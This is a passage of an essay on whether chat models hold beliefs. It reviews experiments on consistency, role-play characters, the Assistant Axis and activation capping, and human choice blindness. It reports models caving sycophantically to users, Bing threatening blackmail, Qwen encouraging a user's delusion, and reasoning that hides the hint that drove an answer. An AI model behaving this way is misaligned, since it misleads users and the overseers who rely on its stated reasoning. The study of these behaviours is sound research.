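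Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that current models meet these conditions, and they think talking of beliefs would be much less helpful if no inner state met them. They set no condition on how beliefs should change over time, although they say it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation. In the case of Rome and New York, a model could therefore meet all four conditions both when it gives its first answer and when it recommends the coat, even if its inner state reversed in between. It would have a belief each time, but nobody could rely on that belief lasting until the next question.

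### Predicting many choices from one belief

Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist idea into an experiment. If a model has some degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, that belief should affect everything the model says and decides about the patient. So a researcher should be able to estimate its strength from some of the model's answers and use that estimate to predict the others.

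They tested nine models, ranging from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, the model read a transcript of a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and had to judge whether a particular player was one. In the social-science cases, the unknown was whether an experiment's average result would be higher under condition A than under condition B.

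Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case, each one separately. One asked for a probability, and two asked for rougher estimates, such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 set the terms of the choice as a probability threshold, a bet, or the relative harm of two kinds of mistake.

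These different framings can be exactly equivalent. Suppose a bet gains *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain is:

*pr* − (1 − *p*)

This is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 9, the bet is worth taking when the probability is above 10%. A model should therefore take this bet for the same patients that it would screen if told to use a threshold of 10%, or if told that missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy person. The experiment set *r* to 2, 4, 9 and 19. A model that gives a patient a 15% chance of having the disease should accept the bet when *r* is 9 or 19 and decline it when *r* is 2 or 4.

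Smolin and Wilder represent the model's degree of belief as a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. They assume that the probabilities it states vary around *z*, and that it becomes more likely to say yes as *z* rises. Their formula for a decision can be written as:

logit *P*(yes) = *β* × [logit(*z*) − logit(*t*)]

where logit(*x*) = ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]. The number *t* is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and *β* is a positive number that measures how sharply its decisions change around that point. For example, suppose *z* is 0.15 and *t* is 0.10. If *β* is 1, the model says yes about 61% of the time, and if *β* is 5, about 91% of the time.

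The formula is deliberately simple. A single number could encode any pattern of answers if the decoding rules were complicated enough, so success with such rules would prove little. Smolin and Wilder also assume that *z* accounts for everything the answers have in common. They fitted the formula to one set of cases and tested it on new ones, either estimating *z* from the model's three probability judgments to predict its decisions, or estimating *z* from the decisions to predict the judgments.

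The formula predicted the most capable models' answers well. Given two cases with different answers, it put them in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. It remained accurate for these models when Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and tested it on the remaining one. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

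The probabilities that the best models stated were also a good guide to what they would choose. The stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power that the formula had when it used all the other available answers.

Weaker models did much worse. Their stated probabilities summarized their other answers less well, and their decisions varied with the framing. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, though this could be risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief, but not ones that work exactly like probabilities. Their answers tend to rise and fall together even when the numbers don't fit the rules of probability. The experiment also left out cases in which a model didn't give readable answers to all 16 questions, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama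 3.1 70B.

The results support interpretationism's claim that crediting a model with beliefs can be useful, but they wouldn't convince a determined sceptic, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A hospital's risk calculator could give each patient a score and use it to answer all the medical questions consistently, and few people would say the calculator believes anything. It is harder to dismiss the idea that language models have beliefs, because nobody programmed them to use one score, and the same formula predicts their choices about patients, werewolves and experiments. Still, the models answered each question in the main experiment separately, with no earlier conversation and no user objecting to the answer.

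### How a system with beliefs could contradict itself

Someone who thinks models have beliefs can explain some contradictions as noise. On this view, the model's degree of belief is the same every time, but it doesn't always lead to the same answer. If a model answers yes to a question with probability *q*, two independent answers will disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). In the example with *z* = 0.15, that probability is about 47% when *β* is 1 and 16% when *β* is 5.

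The belief itself can also vary from one conversation to another. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per domain five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, so the model's weights made some conclusions more likely than others. But two users who ask the same question may get opposite answers because the model's reasoning led it to a different belief in each conversation.

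Noise is a less plausible explanation for the coat, since most capable models should be nearly certain of the latitudes of two famous cities. A better explanation might be that the model's beliefs are fragmented, as people's sometimes are, so that those about latitude affect its answers to some questions and not others. This can be tested, because a model with fragmented beliefs should make the same mistake often when the conversation is about winter and rarely when it is about maps, while noise should spread the mistakes more evenly.

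Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two other explanations. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This could account for contradictions between conversations, but the model made both claims about Rome and New York in the same conversation. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Its unstable answers would then be evidence of lying, not of a lack of beliefs. That might explain why a model gives in to a user who disagrees with it, but the user who asked about a coat hadn't suggested that New York was further north.

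If researchers explain contradictions as lies, they risk calling any answer sincere when it fits the supposed belief and insincere when it doesn't. No answer could then count as evidence that the model lacks the belief. The explanation needs some independent support, such as an inner state that stays the same while the answers change, or other decisions that still fit the original belief.

### Whether easy reversal rules out belief

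Suppose a model says that Rome is further north than New York. The user asks "are you sure?", and the model apologises and says that New York is further north. Beliefs are supposed to help us predict what someone will do. If we had credited the model with believing its first answer, we would have wrongly predicted that it would stand by it. It would be simpler to say that the model goes along with whatever the user seems to want.

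Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this kind of argument the robustness strategy. They compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor reasonably wonders whether the student understands arithmetic or has memorised the answers. Similarly, a model with a certain ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so if it fails at one of them, we should be less confident that it has the ability.

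Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of reasoning but think that people often apply it too quickly, because a failure can have other causes. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The software may give the model the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it doesn't receive the individual letters. This is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People also fail in predictable ways. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs about the story.

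They also discuss what they call the etiological strategy, an attempt to explain away a model's apparent beliefs by pointing to how its behaviour came about. In their view, neither strategy rules out beliefs in language models, and both tend to assume their own conclusions. They recommend treating ordinary talk of a model's beliefs and desires as reasonable until there is good evidence against it, while being more careful about claims that a model is conscious.

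This is a good answer to someone who would deny that a model has any beliefs because of one mistake, but it is less convincing when the model reverses itself often. We know why models miscount the letters in "strawberry", and a defender of belief needs a similar explanation for why a model would abandon something it believes. Sycophancy is the obvious candidate. If it is the cause, a model that has changed its answer about Rome to agree with the user should still rely on the correct answer when the user's approval isn't at stake, for example when it works out which city has longer midsummer days. If the model uses the new answer there too, it has either changed its belief for no good reason or never had one. Experiments that challenge a model on many claims can also show whether it holds on to some more firmly than others.

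The philosopher Grace Helton's work suggests almost the opposite objection. She argues that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence, and a model's weights don't change during a chat. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models can learn from examples and corrections in the transcript. They suggest that a model's weights might hold its standing representations, while its activations hold the beliefs it is currently using. A model could then abandon the correct answer about Rome in one conversation and still give it in the next, because its weights didn't change.

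This answers the objection only when the weights favour an answer. When the models in Guo and colleagues' medical tests declined to choose an answer and then accepted whichever one was suggested, the simplest explanation is that they had no belief to give up. When a model gives the right answer in almost every new conversation, as with the question about Rome, it is more reasonable to say that it has a belief and sometimes fails to act on it.

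## The view that language models play a character

Someone watching *Hamlet* can ask what Hamlet believes about his uncle without asking what the actor believes. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking about chat models in a similar way. On their account, a model produces what the kind of speaker suggested by the transcript would say next. That speaker can have beliefs the way a character in a play does, but it makes little sense to say the model itself literally has beliefs.

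The instructions at the start of a transcript often describe the speaker, for example as a helpful assistant. The model can continue in that voice because its training text includes novels, screenplays, interviews and biographies, which show how many kinds of people talk. The user's tone, the subject and the model's own earlier replies add to the description, and they can lead the model to play a character that its developers never intended. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft built a version of GPT-4 into its search engine Bing, users reported that the chatbot had threatened blackmail and declared its love. Shanahan and colleagues point out that stories are full of rejected lovers and of machines that turn on people.

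Shanahan and colleagues think the model is more like an improvising performer than an actor who has learned a part, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. Many different speakers could have produced the transcript so far, and the model's probabilities for the next token allow for all of them. They borrow a word from physics and say that the characters are in superposition. Each new sentence makes some of the characters less likely.

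### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model says it has thought of an object. In a plain chat, nothing in the transcript names one. The model answers each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, and each answer leaves fewer objects that fit. If the user asks what the object was, the model names one of those that remain. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time.

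Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, describes a version of the game for teaching physics students how language models work. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that its object was man-made and relatively small, and the user eventually guessed that it was a lamp. The user then went back to the question about size and asked it 16 times with the same transcript. The model answered yes 14 times and no twice. The two negative answers prove little by themselves, because "relatively small" is vague. But when the user continued from one of them, the model agreed that its object had four wheels and carried people, and the game ended with a car. A player who had been thinking of a lamp would not have agreed to that.

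*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives a general argument for why this happens. Suppose the transcript of a game of Hangman fits two secret words, and the player guesses a letter that is in only one of them. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret. A model that receives only the transcript has the same input in both cases, so it gives each reply the same probability whichever word is the secret, and it can't be reliably right in both.

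The argument works only if the model could just as easily have chosen a different secret. A model whose weights always led it to the same word could play consistently without writing the word down. Rome's latitude is more like that word, because the model's weights can favour the correct answer on every turn. The game therefore shows that a model may not have made a choice it claims to have made, but it doesn't show that the model lacks settled answers to factual questions.

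Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could also keep a secret by recording it in a hidden monologue. Baldelli and colleagues tested this with four open models playing Hangman. They stopped each game after four turns and made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked about five candidate words, one at a time. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had named and rejected the rest. The models passed in 2–12% of games when they had only the transcript, and in 82–98% when they also kept all their earlier reasoning. A model in a product that keeps its reasoning between turns may therefore really have chosen an object, in the sense of having written it down where the user can't see it.

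### How often a hidden target changes

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked the supposed secret throughout the game. They told one model to secretly choose an item from a list of ten numbers or ten named things, and a second model tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model in the copy which item it had chosen, so the question never appeared in the original game's transcript. They then calculated the share of turns in which the reported item changed.

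| Model | Numbers | Named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

The target changed at least once in nearly every game, often without showing in the conversation. GPT-4o's reported number changed on 43% of turns, but another model that checked GPT-4o's visible answers found no contradictions. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the models that allowed it, so most of the changes in those models probably came from the growing transcript rather than random sampling.

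Luo and colleagues describe this as a belief that drifts. On the role-play account, there may have been no target until the researchers asked for one, and the model may have made up a new one each time. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Luo and colleagues also had the models report their target as a digit from 0 to 9, which they admit is artificial. Claude's rates of 100% for numbers and 12% for named things suggest that the results depend heavily on the details of the task.

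Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested for a secret without asking the model to reveal it. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model chooses a number before hearing the question and answers honestly, its rates of saying yes should add up to 1:

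*P*(yes to 1) + *P*(yes to 2) + … + *P*(yes to 10) = 1

A model that had really chosen a number would score about 1 whatever the range. Most of the models nearly always answered no, so their totals were close to 0. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, but it scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. This rose to only 21% when they told it at every step what its object was, and to 27.5% when they also gave it the correct order of the objects by size, weight and so on. The lack of a fixed object was therefore only part of the problem.

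### How a change of character leads to a contradiction

The role-play account can explain the remark about the coat. The first question suited someone with an atlas, and the model answered as such a person would. Twenty turns later, the transcript read like a chat with a friendly travel adviser, who might well think of New York's cold winters and place the city further north. When the user complained, the model replied as someone defending a mistake would.

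If we treat the possible speakers as separate, the probability of an answer is an average over them:

*P*(answer) = Σₖ *P*(speaker *k*) × *P*(answer | speaker *k*)

All of these probabilities depend on the transcript. Suppose a geographer would say "Rome" with probability 0.95 and a careless travel writer with probability 0.40. If the transcript makes the geographer 90% likely, the model says "Rome" with probability 0.895. If it makes the geographer only 20% likely, the probability falls to 0.51, even though each speaker is as likely to say "Rome" as before. The formula is a simplification, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents separate characters internally.

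Each answer can sound confident because the character giving it is confident, and that character can also be sincere. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, which names France as the world champions. In their view, the model is playing someone who is trying to tell the truth from the standpoint of 2018, when France won. To distinguish this from making something up or playing a liar, they suggest regenerating the answer several times. Invented answers should vary widely, while an honest character's mistake should stay much the same. A liar's answer may also stay the same, but it should change when the conversation is with someone who knows different facts.

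If a model's statements are sincere for its character, it should also defend them and reason from them as the character would. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They looked at false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. A prompt alone made Meta's Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but it hardly changed what a truth probe read from the model's activations.

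The researchers also trained Llama on 300 answers written in each character's voice, then had it assert one of the character's claims and told it that many experts disagreed. It stood by false claims 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would have accepted. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character. This looks more like acting than like sincere belief, because the model defended true claims much more often than false ones. More thorough character training raised the figure for false claims to 62%, so a model can become more committed to what its character says.

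### The assistant axis

Post-training gives chat models a default character, the helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of those averages from the average for the model's ordinary answers. They call the resulting direction in the space of activations the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how much the model is behaving as its default character.

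This direction was close to the one along which the roles differed most. The assistant was near one end, with roles such as evaluator and consultant, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were at the other. Moving the activations towards that end could change who the model claimed to be. Qwen normally said Alibaba had developed it, even when told to act as an economist, but after the change it said it had been born in São Paulo.

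Lu and colleagues also applied the direction to models that had not been post-trained. Moving them towards the assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as people in helpful professions, such as therapists and consultants. The assistant seems to draw on characters the model had already learned from its training text, which fits the role-play account.

Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with another AI model playing the user, to see when models leave this character. Models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, so a model could also return. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of illegal information. After several ordinary requests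 for explanations, it returned to the assistant range and refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

In another conversation, a user suggested that Qwen was conscious, and it at first answered cautiously. As the user kept pushing, the model's activations moved away from the assistant end. When the user said their family was worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." Lu and colleagues then replayed the user's messages while keeping the activations near the assistant end, and the model gave more measured answers and didn't encourage the delusion.

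They call this method activation capping. It sets a minimum position along the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along the axis, and *τ* is the minimum. If the position is above *τ*, nothing changes. If *τ* is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3*v* to raise the position to 5. Lu and colleagues applied this method at several layers of Qwen and Llama. When prompts told the models to play harmful characters, the method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without making the models worse at tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

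These experiments used simulated users, and the models weren't among the most capable available and didn't reason before answering. Lu and colleagues also didn't measure whether capping makes a model less likely to contradict itself about facts. Capping might not have prevented the mistake about the coat, because practical questions tended to keep models close to the assistant, and what to pack for a trip is a practical question. If a change of character caused the mistake, it was probably subtler than a move away from the assistant.

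### Whether the assistant is the real speaker

Shanahan and colleagues say that a chat model is "role-play all the way down" and has no true voice of its own. But they were writing mainly about models that had not been post-trained, and they acknowledge that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down after post-training. If post-training produces one character that appears in almost every conversation with much the same knowledge and values, it may be reasonable to treat that character as the speaker and ask what it believes.

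Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns from text to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Someone using a chatbot is then interacting with something like a character in a story. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely this explains the behaviour of AI assistants. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose work Sturgeon and colleagues discuss, distinguishes between merely playing a role and realising it. If a model realised the Assistant, it could have the Assistant's beliefs, and the role-play account would no longer be an alternative to the view that models have beliefs.

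The evidence on how stable the assistant character is remains mixed. The models that Lu and colleagues tested stopped playing it fairly easily in some conversations, but ordinary requests brought Qwen back to it. Some of a model's own habits also persist when it plays other characters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had six models play characters in 40 stories and compared their choices with what the same models chose without a character. In about three out of four cases, the model's default choice was already one that the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model tended to hold back when the character would have pressed on. This caution doesn't belong to any one character, whatever its cause, which is hard to reconcile with the view that everything a model does is role-play.

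The idea that models play characters could explain anything, as could the suggestion that they contradict themselves because they lie. On the role-play account, a consistent model is playing a consistent character, and a model that contradicts itself has either changed characters or is playing someone who contradicts themselves. The Assistant Axis offers independent evidence of which character a model is playing, but it is too crude to distinguish a geographer from a travel writer. The model's answers to other questions might be more useful.

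### What the view predicts

If a change of character causes a contradiction, several answers should change together in ways that suit the new character. For example, a model that has started to talk like a careless travel writer should also become less reliable about distances and time zones.

Researchers could test this by changing the speaker and the subject separately. They could ask about winter coats in a conversation that reads like an interview with a geographer, and about maps in one that reads like a travel blog. The role-play account predicts more mistakes in the travel blog, even though the subject is maps. Fragmented beliefs, or an association between cold and the north, would cause more mistakes when the subject is winter, whoever seems to be speaking.

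The role-play account also predicts that a model can return to its original answer without new evidence. If the conversation starts to sound like a geography lesson again, the model should go back to saying that Rome is further north, even if nobody has mentioned the mistake. A person who had really changed their mind would need a reason to change it back.

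## The view that the difference from people is one of degree

People also contradict themselves, invent reasons for things they have done, and talk confidently about subjects they know little about. Some people therefore think the difference between chat models and people is one of degree. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took roughly this position in 2023, when he said that people confabulate all the time and that language models do much the same. To confabulate is to make up a memory or an explanation without intending to deceive anyone.

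People who hold this view can accept that models are less reliable than humans. They object that critics compare models with an idealised person, who has one consistent set of beliefs and knows the reasons for all of them. Real people make mistakes much like the one about the coat. In 1981 the psychologist Barbara Tversky reported that most of the students she asked put Philadelphia north of Rome, although Rome is about two degrees further north. They seemed to remember Europe and the United States as lying side by side. A traveller who had just read the correct latitudes of Rome and New York could easily go back to relying on that mental map when deciding which coat to pack.

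### Choice blindness

The best evidence that people contradict themselves without noticing comes from Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues. They showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and then used a stage magic technique to hand them the one they had rejected. According to Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

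Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed a new set of statements, two of which meant the opposite of the originals. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to have strongly supported it. The experimenter then asked the participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

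Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, even counting those where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Those who noticed a reversal usually assumed that they had misread the statement. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing. Participants noticed more often when they had a strong opinion on the particular statement, but they still missed about a third of the reversals when their original answer was at one end of the scale.

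In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues had people rate 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. While each participant filled in the form, the experimenter secretly prepared a second set of answers that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the first. The 113 participants who received altered answers corrected only 22% of those they had to explain. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92% of them accepted a total that put them in the wrong camp.

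Hall and colleagues report that up to 48% of these voters were willing to consider changing sides, including 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment. Only 10% switched from firmly supporting one coalition to firmly supporting the other, while another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.

Results elsewhere have varied. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found choice blindness in Argentina, but the altered answers did not change how people intended to vote. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the altered answers in one experiment and 41% in another. They may have corrected fewer in the first because it used the paper trick, and people don't expect the answers on a paper form to change, whereas they know that computers malfunction. It is fairly reasonable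 to trust a form you have just filled in, so some participants may have treated it as good evidence of what they thought.

Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that these people had no real opinions, because it would mean that about half of Swedes had no opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Someone defending the idea that models have beliefs can use the same reasoning, since a speaker who is easily led to argue for the opposite view may still have had a view to begin with.

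But the people in these experiments kept some trace of their original opinions. Rieznik and colleagues found that participants were less confident in the altered answers even when they didn't notice the alteration. A similar defence of a model would be stronger if researchers found a similar trace in it, such as an internal state that still favoured Rome after the model had said New York.

### False feedback, repetition and unstable opinions

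People can also hold on to a belief after losing all the evidence for it. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave students the unfamiliar task of telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some students that they had done well and others that they had done badly, then revealed that the scores had been chosen at random in advance. The students accepted this explanation, but the false scores continued to influence how they rated their own ability. When the experimenters also explained how such impressions can outlast their evidence, the students' false beliefs about their ability generally disappeared.

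Repetition can make a false claim more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read some statements and later judge whether those and some new ones are true, and they tend to call the repeated statements true more often. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition also affected judgments about things the participants knew. Researchers had assumed that knowledge would protect people, so that, for example, reading twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean would not lead anyone to believe it.

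This finding is now in dispute. Fazio and colleagues explained it by suggesting that a feeling of familiarity can settle the question before people consult what they know. On the rival explanation, people consult their knowledge first and rely on familiarity only when they find nothing relevant. Let *K* be the probability that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the probability that familiarity leads them to answer "true", and *G* the probability that they guess "true". For a false statement, the two explanations predict:

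familiarity first: *P*("true") = *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

knowledge first: *P*("true") = (1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*]

Suppose *K* is 0.9 and *G* is 0.5, and that repeating the statement raises *F* from 0 to 0.2. The share of people who call the statement true then rises from 5% to 24% if familiarity comes first, but only to 6% if knowledge comes first.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) describes two new experiments with 324 people, in which a refined version of the knowledge-first explanation fitted the answers much better. Repetition still had a small effect on obviously false statements. What people know may therefore protect them better than Fazio's experiments suggested.

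Political surveys provide older evidence that people's opinions are unstable. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, so many people changed their answers in both directions that most of them appeared to be answering at random. Converse concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on these issues but answered anyway. Later researchers blamed much of the instability on vague questions.

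Random answers can be hard to spot. If a proportion *s* of people have a settled opinion on a yes-or-no question and the rest toss a coin each time, the share who give the same answer twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If *s* is 0.4, 70% of people give the same answer twice, although only 40% have a settled opinion.

Converse's results show that people, like models, answer questions on which they have no settled view. But he took people's unstable answers as evidence that they had no opinion, and by the same reasoning a model's unstable answers would be evidence that it has no belief. The comparison with people supports crediting the model with a belief only if we have some other reason to think those people believed what they said.

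### How someone can believe inconsistent things

In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis described an inconsistency in his own beliefs. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs could not all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, that different fragments guided him in different situations, and that no fragment contained all three claims. When he put the three together, he changed his mind and decided that both the street and the railway ran roughly from northeast to southwest.

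Andy Egan argues that fragmentation can even be useful, because people form some beliefs automatically and a mistake does less harm if it can't spread to everything else they think. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe what a person knows by listing the information available to them for each task. For example, many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but they immediately agree that "dreamt" does. They had this information all along, but it wasn't available to them for the task of finding a word.

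Fragmented beliefs might explain the remark about the coat, but they fit less well with the model's reply when the user complained. Lewis stopped holding his three beliefs once he noticed the conflict, whereas the model defended both claims after the user pointed out the conflict. A person might do that too, out of embarrassment or stubbornness, but we would then suspect that they no longer believed one of them.

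Some inconsistency is reasonable even after a person notices it. An author can believe every claim in her book and still write in the preface that the book is bound to contain mistakes. If she is right about the mistakes, at least one of the claims is false, so her beliefs cannot all be true. David Makinson presented this as a paradox in 1965.

Thinking in terms of credences makes it less puzzling. Suppose the book contains 300 claims, the author gives each a credence of 0.99, and the claims are independent of one another. Her credence that they are all true should be:

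0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A writer who is 99% sure of each of 300 independent claims in her book should also be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. A chat model may likewise be reasonable in answering a question firmly above a notice that it can make mistakes.

But the preface paradox doesn't justify the remark about the coat. If *n* claims can't all be true, a rational person's credences in them can add up to at most *n* − 1. For the 300 claims and the statement in the preface, the average credence can be as high as 0.997. For Lewis's three beliefs the limit is about 0.67, and for a claim and its denial it is 0.5. So a person can rationally be nearly certain of each of several hundred claims that can't all be true, but not of both "Rome is further north" and "New York is further north".

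### The reasons people and models give

People often don't know why they made a choice. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson presented evidence for this in 1977, including an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Wu reports that the shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they instead described differences in quality that did not exist.

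Researchers have found similar gaps in the reasons that models give. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

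Another experiment by Anthropic researchers in 2025 is closer to the one with the stockings. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one part of the computation estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. It probably learned that explanation from text about arithmetic, separately from learning how to add.

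These figures don't show that models are more honest about their reasons than the shoppers were. The shoppers had little cause to mention position, because it isn't a good reason to prefer a pair of stockings, whereas a careful person might cite a professor's opinion. The shoppers also explained their choices afterward, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 wrote their reasoning before answering, so the reasoning could have helped cause an answer even though it left out the hint.

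The human evidence weakens the argument that a model's beliefs are unjustified because it can't say what really caused them. By that standard, many ordinary human beliefs would be unjustified too. A reason can be good even if it didn't cause the belief. Someone who first learned from a quiz that Rome is further north can still justify her belief by looking up the latitudes. A model's reason can be good in the same way, though it isn't reliable evidence of how the model arrived at its answer.

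### A test of choice blindness in people and models

Wu had both people and models pick the better of two AI-written answers, a common way of collecting human preferences for post-training. Wu recruited 50 people online. After four of each person's comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, labelled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of the swaps.

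One participant, asked why people call Lucifer the morning star, chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page swapped it for an answer saying that Lucifer was itself a planet, which the participant praised as "specific and accurate". Other participants didn't report a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered something about it.

Wu then had 15 language models make 200 such choices each. After each choice, Wu thanked the model for preferring the other answer and asked it to explain why. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In an early trial, DeepSeek-V3 accepted a false account of its choice, praising the answer it had just called unhelpful and criticising the one it had recommended.

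Most of the models did much better than people on these numbers, but the conditions were different because the people couldn't look back at their original choice, whereas each model's choice and reasons were still in its transcript. Wu therefore repeated the test with only the label of the chosen answer left in the model's first reply. Four of the 15 models then accepted false accounts significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

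Wu concludes that models notice the error by matching text rather than through genuine self-monitoring. The results support this for only some of the models, because six almost always noticed the error with or without the reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the opposite of its chosen answer about half the time, even though the transcript still showed its choice. This is odder than human forgetfulness, since a person who did the same with their own written answer in front of them would seem not to have read it.

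When the user described a model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind, the median model among the 13 with usable results gave in 91.4% of the time. Wu did not run this part of the experiment on people, so we can't say from this result how much more easily models give in than people do.

### Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o

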